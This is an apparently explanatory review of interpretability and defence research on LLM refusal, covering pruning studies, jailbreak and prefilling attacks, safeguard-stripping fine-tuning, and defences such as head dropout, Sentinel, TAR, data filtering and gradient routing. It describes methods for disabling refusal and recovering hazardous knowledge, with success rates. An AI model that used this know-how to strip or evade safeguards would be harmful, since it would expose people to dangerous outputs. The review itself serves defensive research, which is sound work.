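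Within each layer, the sets selected for malware and physical harm also shared many weights, while sets for harmful answers shared almost none with a set for trivia questions. The low overlap with trivia is partly expected, because the method had already excluded weights that matter for ordinary answers.

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*. The revised title replaces "unified" with "shared across harm types", which fits the evidence better. The transfer results show that different kinds of harmful answer share some weights, but each kind could also depend on weights of its own.

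Recognition of harm seems to vary more by category than refusal does. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an online analysis of one model's training, found that the directions for different types of harm are related but don't converge on a single direction.

What the shared weights do is less clear. Pruned models refuse more often, and Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the weights normally inhibit refusal. Such weights would affect responses to every kind of harmful request, whatever knowledge the answer required. More frequent refusal can't explain the whole effect, since pruning also made harmful answers rarer when refusal was disabled.

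### Recognition and explanation after pruning

Orgad and colleagues then checked whether pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the danger. The pruned models refused to discuss most of these requests, so the researchers supplied a neutral or expected opening for the answer. All results in the table except the refusal rates use those openings.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-14B, before → after |
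|---|---|---|
| Harmful-answer score (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Harmful requests labeled harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests labeled harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Refusals when asked to explain | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

The paper describes recognition and explanation as largely preserved. This is a fair description of Llama's explanations, but the pruned Llama also labeled about a third of harmless requests harmful. Part of its apparent recognition may therefore be a tendency to label requests harmful whether or not they are.

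In the reverse experiment, the researchers removed the weights with the most positive scores, which work against harmful answers. Refusals nearly disappeared, and the models answered harmful requests fluently. Either refusal or harmful generation can therefore fail while the other still works, which is good evidence that the two depend on at least partly different weights.

Refusing and recognizing harm were harder to separate. After the same pruning, Llama labeled only 61% of harmless requests harmless, and Qwen labeled only 63% of harmful requests harmful. Wei and colleagues' method removes about 2,600 times as many weights, and with it Qwen labeled only 18% of harmful requests harmful. Qwen also gave strange explanations. When asked why a request to pirate software was harmful, it replied that "pirate software" might mean games about pirates.

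This seems to conflict with the finding that harmfulness signals survive fine-tuning against refusal. But Orgad and colleagues tested what the models wrote, while Zhao and colleagues measured activations. A pruned model might still carry the harmfulness signal but be unable to use it in an answer. Training a probe on the pruned models' activations would help settle this.

The sets of weights for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm overlapped little, though more than chance would predict. Their Jaccard indices, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one, were all below 0.033. For two sets of equal size, this means at most about 6% of their weights are shared. Random sets this small would share around one weight in 100,000.

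Low overlap also doesn't prove that the mechanisms are independent. Pruning weights for one function sometimes affected another, and the researchers suggest that a weight may help with refusal without being among the highest-ranked weights for it.

### The search for a location

If refusal works like a gate, removing its weights in a few neighboring blocks should be enough to disable it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning the selected weights only within a continuous range of blocks. They counted a range as successful if this gave a StrongREJECT score within 0.05 of the score from pruning the selected weights everywhere.

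They first tried each half of the model. If one half succeeded, they divided it again and then trimmed the surviving range one block at a time. If neither half succeeded, they tried ranges of the same length at other positions. The table shows the results, with blocks numbered from 0. For harmful answers, a lower score means pruning worked better.

| Model | Blocks in model | Range sufficient to disable refusal | Harmful-answer score, pruned everywhere | Harmful-answer score, best half of the model |
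|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11–15 | 0.35 | 0.32 (blocks 2–17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 24–29 | 0.13 | 0.36 (blocks 15–38) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 40–46 | 0.46 | 0.62 (blocks 32–63) |

Pruning within five to seven consecutive blocks was enough to disable refusal. Harmful generation was spread across more blocks. In Llama, pruning within half the blocks reproduced the full effect on harmful generation, but the best range of eight blocks only lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.61. In the Qwen models, even half the blocks weren't enough to reproduce the full effect.

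The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers used Wei and colleagues' method for refusal, which removes far more weights than the method for harmful answers. If those weights are spread fairly evenly, the five blocks in Llama would contain hundreds of times as many pruned weights as the whole set for harmful answers. Refusal may look more concentrated partly because the method damaged each block more. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of pruned weights would be fairer.

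A successful range also shows only where refusal can be broken. If refusal passes through a chain of steps, damage to any one step could stop it. The range in Llama-3.1-8B is in the middle of the network, well before the late MLP layers that Weng and colleagues found write most of the shift toward refusal words. The two results are consistent if the late layers depend on something the middle layers compute.

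### What preference training adds

Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that it changes more than refusal, contrary to the two-part picture. When the models were given a harmful opening, pruning that lowered trivia scores by at most 5 points reduced harmful answers by 47.5% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 92.2% in the instruct version.

OLMo-3-7B has checkpoints from each stage of training, so the effects of pruning can be compared across stages. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate example replies, and in preference training it learns to favor the better of two replies. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful answers that pruning achieved while lowering the score on trivia questions by at most 10 points.

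| OLMo-3-7B checkpoint | Reduction, refusal not disabled | Reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | not tested |
| After long-context training | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised training | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After preference training | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

Pruning the model after supervised training reduced harmful answers largely by making it refuse more. The share of replies containing refusals or warnings rose from 46% to 96%, and disabling refusal removed much of the benefit. Pruning after preference training cut harmful answers by over 90% even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues infer that training first creates a refusal gate and later concentrates the weights critical for harmful answers into a small, separable set.

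The order of events in OLMo-3 does not establish the cause, because the preference-trained checkpoint has had more training of every kind. The researchers acknowledge that isolating the effect of preference training would need a controlled experiment. Other models offer some support. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, showed a reduction of only 39.7% with refusal disabled and the same limit on lost accuracy. Model size also matters. In the Qwen2.5 instruct models, pruning could not separate harmful answers from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, but it separated them well at 14 and 32 billion.

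### Why the knowledge is probably still there

Orgad and colleagues report that fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' harmful answers. That is too few to teach a model about malware, poisons and everything else in the tests, so much of what it wrote afterward must already have been in its weights.

The recovery was incomplete, and StrongREJECT scores tended to overstate it. A judge model rated how useful each answer would be to an attacker, from 1 to 10. Answers from unpruned models with the same fine-tuning had a median rating of 9, while the pruned models gave many more answers rated between 1 and 4. Asked for a tool to automate fake reviews, the unpruned Llama wrote a detailed specification. The pruned one only named the tool and described it in a sentence, but StrongREJECT scored its answer 0.81, compared with 0.95 for the original. The missing detail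 could mean that pruning removed some knowledge, or that 30 examples were too few to restore full access to it.

The researchers also tested whether the method could isolate knowledge at all, by using it to select and prune weights for recalling the answers to 1,000 trivia questions. In all three models, the ability to produce harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy. Weights for factual recall evidently support many other abilities, so pruning can't remove them as cleanly as it removes the weights for harmful answers.

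This contrast also shows that the method doesn't find a separable set of weights for every ability. But trivia covers a huge range of subjects, and a narrow field of knowledge would be a fairer comparison. Guo and colleagues changed what models said about basketball players while leaving almost all their answers about other athletes correct, although they did this by training MLP layers rather than pruning. The trivia result is therefore good evidence that general recall is hard to remove, but we can infer little from it about whether specific hazardous knowledge would be.

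### Side effects and the missing count

Pruning also affected harmless requests on subjects close to ones that models refuse. Orgad and colleagues tested ordinary questions about financial advice, since models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%, and the share of questions that got a long answer fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all the questions, but 73.0% of the smaller model's replies and 45.9% of the larger model's began with an apology.

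Standard tests largely did not reveal this problem, since most scores changed little. The biggest drop was on following instructions. The researchers present their results as insight into how models work and say the method is not ready for use as a defense.

Orgad and colleagues pruned both attention and MLP matrices but don't report how many of the selected weights came from each, an important number for the dispute about components. They must have had the counts, because they matched the random control to the selected set matrix by matrix. The study separates functions and, less firmly, the layers they depend on, but it does not settle which type of component matters.

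Researchers could find this number by comparing the pruned models Orgad has posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with the originals and counting the weights that are now zero. The count would need careful interpretation because MLP layers have more weights to begin with. A more informative test would be to prune only the selected attention weights, then only the selected MLP weights, and compare the answers the model writes in each case.

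## Making refusal harder to break

If refusal depends on a few components, a defender could train the model to spread it across more of them, or keep those few fixed while training the model on something else. How much either method helps depends on whether an attacker can only send prompts or can also change the weights.

### Spreading refusal over more components

Huang and colleagues turned refusals into harmful answers by masking 50 of Llama-3's attention heads, and they argue that jailbreak prompts exploit the same weakness. For each prompt to Llama-2, they added up the refusal signal from the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction. Jailbreaks consistently lowered this total, though different jailbreaks weakened different heads. This is only a correlation, since any prompt that gets past refusal will probably come with a weaker refusal signal, whatever the cause.

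Huang and colleagues' remedy is attention head-level dropout (AHD). While the model trains on harmful instructions, AHD switches off each head with a probability of 0.5 and doubles the output of the others, which keeps the expected total the same. The model has to refuse with whichever heads remain, so it can't rely on a few. All heads stay on for harmless instructions. They fine-tuned four chat models this way on 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, using the models' own earlier replies as targets. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies under four automated jailbreaks, before and after AHD.

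| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen-2 | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

The models lost little usefulness. Across seven standard tests, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points, for Llama-2 on a set of science questions. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-2's refusal rate rose from 79% to 81%, and the other three models refused slightly less often than before.

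After AHD, masking heads also raised the rate of harmful answers much more gradually, which supports the claim that refusal had spread. But the main results compare AHD with the original models, not with models that had the same extra training without dropout, so some of the improvement may come from the training data. AHD also leaves the MLP layers alone. In the toy model of refusal, extra trigger heads would not protect against someone disabling the MLP layer.

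Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, apply the same idea to MLP neurons. If a is a neuron's activation and L is the model's loss on a refusal, they score the neuron by averaging

max(0, −a · ∂L/∂a)

which estimates how much harder refusing would become without it. They switch off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training, along with a random 15% of the others at each step, and train only the MLP layers. Afterward they switch every neuron back on.

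The researchers tested this by pruning safety neurons and giving the models 313 harmful prompts. After the strongest pruning attack, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave 279 harmful answers, the version with ordinary safety training gave 245, and the version with distributed training gave 9. In Llama-3.2-3B the figures were 176, 22 and 7, so ordinary safety training accounted for most of the improvement there. Scores on other abilities generally rose (from 74% to 81% on school mathematics in Qwen2.5-7B), but the training data included reasoning problems, which could hide damage to those abilities.

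*NeuronGuard* (2026) also identifies the important neurons again as training proceeds and ablates the new ones. *Mask2Shield* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that such training forces an attacker to remove more of the network and so do more damage to the model's other abilities.

Refusal directions can also have backups. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal in one model, but Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that this gives little protection if removing one of them is enough to stop refusal. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it everywhere in the network, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this with all the directions found so far removed. Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts. The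 compliance figure may be slightly inflated because the training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, one of the two collections used to measure it.

### Strengthening refusal without training

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, strengthen refusal by setting parts of a finished model to zero. They work with rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number in the matrix's output. At the last token of the prompt, they compute the margin

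m = average score of refusal words − average score of compliance words

and estimate how much each row raises or lowers m. They look for rows that lower m more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones, penalize rows that matter for ordinary text, and zero the highest-ranked, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the total. The edit therefore removes weights that push the model toward compliance.

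The paper compared two ways of making these estimates. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from m and divides the credit among components, working backward one layer at a time. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of m along a path. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows chosen by either method raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Before the edit, it had refused 49% of the hate prompts. Zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer was much less effective. For example, the model refused 26% of crime prompts after random rows were zeroed, compared with 93% for the rows chosen by relevance propagation.

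Yet the two methods chose mostly different rows. The Jaccard index of their top 1% was between 0.03 and 0.06, which means that they shared roughly 6% to 11% of their choices. That both methods worked with so little overlap suggests that compliance doesn't depend on one special set of rows. Suppose instead that ten rows each push toward compliance with a strength of 1, and the rest of the model pushes toward refusal with a strength of 8. Removing any three of the ten leaves a push of 7 toward compliance, so two methods could remove entirely different rows and both make the model refuse.

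Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on a redundant set of rows, but they removed rows that work against refusal. Their experiment shows that there are many ways to make a model refuse more. A defender needs to know whether refusal survives when an attacker removes the components that support it, which this experiment did not test.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 78% of the rows that relevance propagation ranked highest were in the matrices that feed the MLP neurons. This is weaker evidence for the MLP view than it looks, because those matrices contain about two-thirds of all the rows the method could choose from.

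The edited models' side effects make them unsuitable for practical use, and Eswar and colleagues label them as not for deployment. The models refused 57% to 88% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 30%. The edits for hate and crime lowered scores on school mathematics by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the method had to zero up to about 10% of the rows, and the mathematics score fell to zero. The classifier that counted refusals also responds to refusal wording, so some of the gain may come from changes in phrasing. High refusal rates on a separate set of harmful prompts make it less likely that phrasing explains the whole effect.

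### Adding a reminder when the internal signals disagree

Sentinel, from Weng and colleagues, leaves the weights unchanged. It reads two internal scores after the model has processed a request but before it starts to answer, then decides whether to add a reminder to the request. The recognition score P comes from probes on attention outputs, and the decision score D comes from the Refusal Writing Score of MLP layers:

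P = average standardized probe score over the chosen attention layers

D = average RWS_MLP over the chosen MLP layers

Harmful requests that the model refuses score high on both P and D, and ordinary requests score low on both. Jailbreaks depart from this pattern in different ways. ReNeLLM, which disguises a harmful request by rewriting it and nesting it in another task, produced the lowest P and succeeded most often. Two other attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, left P higher but still produced a low D, so the model may have partly detected the harm without this leading to a refusal. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused had a higher P than similar ones it answered.

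A classifier uses the layer-by-layer values behind P and D to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to comply. Sentinel then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. The table gives error rates averaged over eight models.

| Method | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of harmless requests that models had wrongly refused | Average |
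|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 61.6% |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% | 39.5% |
| Helpfulness reminder every time | 68.2% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 42.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 40.1% |
| Sentinel, P only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% | 38.1% |
| Sentinel, D only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% | 35.0% |
| Sentinel, P and D | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% | 30.3% |

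The rates are high because Weng and colleagues chose jailbreaks that had already worked and harmless requests that models had already refused. Using both scores worked better than using either one alone, which suggests that recognition and refusal writing carry different information.

Whether Sentinel is the best choice depends on how a defender weighs the errors. The average counts all three equally, but someone mainly worried about jailbreaks would get fewer harmful answers from Llama Guard or a constant safety reminder. Sentinel's advantage is that it wrongly refuses far fewer harmless requests. The data split kept versions of the same request together, which guards against memorized requests but doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack. Anyone who has the weights can also leave Sentinel out, because it runs alongside the model.

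### Refusal in the first few tokens

Refusal can be fragile because of when it happens in the answer, as well as which components produce it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models at each token of a harmful answer. The next-token probabilities of the chat and base models differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that.

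The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor, which leaves the model likely to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. The opening words can have a large effect even without safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test requests, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

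Attackers can use the same effect in reverse by supplying the start of a harmful answer. Given five tokens of such an answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. To counter this, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 artificial examples in which the reply often begins harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, then switches to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

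| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix (AdvBench prompts) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct prompts) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate against a fixed reference model in a general comparison of answer quality fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The optimized suffix still worked nearly a fifth of the time, so extending refusal deeper into the answer does not stop every jailbreak.

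*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a probe for harmful requests drops to slightly above chance once the model has started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal becomes clear again if the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn appear partway through the answer. The information about harm may therefore remain in the model but be missing from the activations at ordinary answer tokens. This would fit Weng and colleagues' finding that refusal writing peaks just before the answer begins. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) takes as its starting point that safety training acts mainly on the opening tokens, and trains the model to use those tokens to assess the request and record a decision before it answers.

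### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (October 2024), Li and Kim proposed finding the units that matter for safety and keeping them fixed during fine-tuning. These units are neurons and channels in both attention and MLP layers. Li and Kim gave each unit two scores, one from prompts that test safety and one from prompts that test general ability. Each score is how much the unit's activation varied across the prompts, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights.

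Units with a much higher score for safety made up 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Pruning them raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered accuracy on general tests by only about 1 percentage point. About 70% of the units seemed to serve both purposes. Li and Kim then fine-tuned the models on two collections of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly, while freezing different units. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged highly harmful.

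| Model and training data | Before | Nothing frozen | Safety units and top 6% of shared units frozen | Safety units and all shared units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2, Dolly | 0.3 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3, Alpaca | 3.0 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3, Dolly | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.2 | 23.6 |

Freezing roughly halved the damage in Llama-2 but did much less for Llama-3. The strongest protection for Llama-2 also meant freezing over 70% of its units, which leaves much less of the model free to learn. (The Llama-3 experiments aren't directly comparable, because limited computing power led Li and Kim to freeze its first 12 blocks.)

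Later work has made this approach look less promising. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) states that freezing preserves basic safety but limits how well a model can adapt. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reviews such defenses and reports that freezing safety-critical neurons does not generally prevent later fine-tuning attacks.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested a related idea on five models. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights and removed those directions from later fine-tuning updates. The fine-tuning data was 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples. Removing the directions reduced harmful behavior, but it also reduced the gain in mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harm at a similar rate with less loss of mathematical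 ability. These results count against protecting directions in the weights. They don't rule out protecting individual neurons, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test.

The more recent *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) suggests that refusal fails at a late step. In its experiments, fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples could raise attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Fine-tuning made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive as before to small weight changes in the last MLP layer's output matrix, but answers to science questions only 1.2 times as sensitive. The internal refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal now grew larger. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal, so fine-tuning had probably disrupted the link between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them without erasing either ability.

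This would explain why protecting units chosen for their general importance to safety can fail, if small changes to late MLP layers are enough to break refusal. The remedies that Guo, Chen and colleagues tried, including LoRA (training small added matrices instead of all the weights), helped after a little fine-tuning but became less effective with more data. Even the short-term benefit may depend on the setup, since Li and Kim had found that after training on Dolly, 27.2% of Llama-2's answers were highly harmful with LoRA and 18.8% with full fine-tuning.

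Qi and colleagues protect the opening tokens instead of particular components. Let Δ be the log-probability that the original chat model gives a training token, minus the log-probability that the model being trained gives it. Their method multiplies the usual training gradient for that token by

w = 2 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

At the start of training, Δ is 0 and w is 1, so the token has its normal effect. As the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model, Δ becomes negative and w shrinks. If the token becomes ten times as likely, w falls to 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, which makes it hard to change how an answer begins and easy to change what follows.

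After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate was 4.6% with this constraint and 88.9% without it. When the model was fine-tuned on three ordinary tasks, the constraint reduced performance only slightly on two, but it lowered accuracy on the third, school mathematics, from 41.7% to 37.4%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) takes a similar approach but applies the strong constraint to tokens associated with safety, wherever they occur.

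A company can impose such a constraint on customers who fine-tune its models, but not on people who download the weights. Without the constraint, six training steps on the 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success from 1.5% to 87.9%. The version trained to recover from harmful openings also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. Spreading, protecting or strengthening refusal makes harmful answers harder to get, but anyone who gets past it can still reach the harmful knowledge unless that knowledge is removed from the weights.

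## Safeguards that survive further training

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take the copies back, and anyone with a copy can retrain it. Any safeguard that still works after release has to be in the weights themselves.

Current safeguards in a model's weights rarely survive further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. They used nine kinds of attack, mostly fine-tuning, and searched for the best settings for each. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general-knowledge test by at most 10%. For every model, at least one of these attacks produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, which means the answers were mostly compliant and usable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take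 only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also reports that most developers of leading open-weight models publish no tests of this kind, and identifies only one exception, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

No safeguard can stop an attacker who has the dangerous text and enough computing power, because the attacker can teach the model the subject. At best, a developer can make retraining as hard as teaching a model that never had the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which Łucki and colleagues used to recover knowledge from RMU models, is a useful test of whether a safeguard has removed any knowledge.

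Developers have tried several strategies based on different assumptions about where harmful knowledge is in the model. TAR leaves the knowledge where pretraining put it and is meant to make it hard to recover. Data filtering is meant to keep it out of the model. Gradient routing confines it to chosen parameters during pretraining, and REX is meant to move it into removable experts afterward.

### Training against simulated attacks

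Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearses the attack during training. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then repeats these steps, 750 times in the experiments on hazardous knowledge:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
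2. Measure how well the safeguard has held in the attacked copy.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would work less well, while preserving its other abilities.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the training minimizes

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked copy still lacks the hazardous knowledge, and L_retain is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of 64 steps of fine-tuning is impractical, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as adding a fixed shift δ to θ. They calculate the gradient at θ + δ and apply it to θ.

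The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When it rewarded the model for raising the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Rewarding uncertain (high-entropy) predictions instead blocked the simulated attack throughout.

TAR was tested on Llama-3-8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives WMDP accuracy before the attacks and average accuracy after them.

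| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | Other subjects (MMLU), no safeguard → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

RMU lost most of its effect, while TAR kept the scores fairly close to chance. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7.5 to 12.6 points. Averages also make a defense look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up less consistently against methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, and against some learning rates outside its training range.

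TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Its conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

TAR has done poorly in later evaluations. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left it out of their comparisons because it was expensive and delicate to train. They also cite two earlier evaluations in which it did not resist fine-tuning well and made the model's writing less fluent. The released TAR model is one of the 21 that Hossain and colleagues broke, although they measured compliance with harmful requests, not WMDP scores. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that simple attacks work against both TAR and SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. According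 to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of defenses against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands of steps, but outside testers find that the best ones last only several hundred.

TAR's weakness probably follows from its objective, which is only to make certain training runs fail. The model can meet this objective without losing any facts. An attacker who uses a different optimizer or learning rate changes the weights in a different way, and may still recover those facts.

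### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea that a model can't output information it never learned. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology.

The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removes all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% of a final stage. The milder version differs only in the final stage, where it keeps flagged documents that a classifier labels safe and so removes 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

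The researchers also corrected the test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP (WMDP-Bio). They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second version of the test, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers check which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The filtered models scored at about chance on this second version and showed no loss of knowledge outside biology.

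O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about hazardous biology, the collection that accompanies WMDP. They trained on it twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two GPUs. They estimate that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Their main comparison was with *circuit breaking*, a relative of RMU that pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original direction.

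Circuit breaking quickly stopped working when models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that circuit breaking had only blocked access to it.

How far the result extends to stronger models is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model. They also accept that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. They expect obtaining the dangerous text to be harder than running more steps. The WMDP collections and questions cost over $200,000 to create, even though they are deliberately less dangerous than truly hazardous material.

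Filtered models can also still use biology supplied in the prompt, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. However, no combination resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

Filtering pretraining data seems to work much better for removing knowledge than for producing refusal. When other researchers filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, the resulting chat models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn specific facts, but can acquire a tendency, such as complying with harmful requests, without specific documents. If they are right, filtering alone won't produce reliable refusal, and developers would still have to train it separately.

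### Confining knowledge during pretraining

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and the model still learns from any document the filter misses. Gradient routing is meant to limit the damage from such mistakes. The developer keeps the dangerous text in the training data but restricts what the model learns from it to a part of the network that will later be deleted.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the general method. During training, the optimizer uses gradients to update the model's parameters. Gradient routing first multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text, usually 1 where learning is allowed and 0 where it isn't. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed the gradients from virology-related words to chosen dimensions of the MLP layers, then deleted those dimensions. After a short retraining on hazardous biology text, the model's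 loss on such text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on ordinary web text was 0.032 higher.

In *Gradient Routing*, the masks also block part of the signal that other parameters learn from. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid this with *selective gradient masking*, which calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update. It treats text in three ways:

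| Text | While the model reads it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | Whole network active | Removable part only |
| Labeled harmless | Removable part set to zero | The rest of the network only |
| Uncertain | Whole network active | All |

During training, the developer sets the removable part to zero on harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets that part to zero permanently.

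The method's treatment of uncertain text lets it tolerate labeling mistakes. Once the removable part has begun to specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes the same part. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable part, the model knew as much Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 tokens would have taught it, or about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. The leak into the rest of the model shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

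Their more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each block, the removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had learned from everything.

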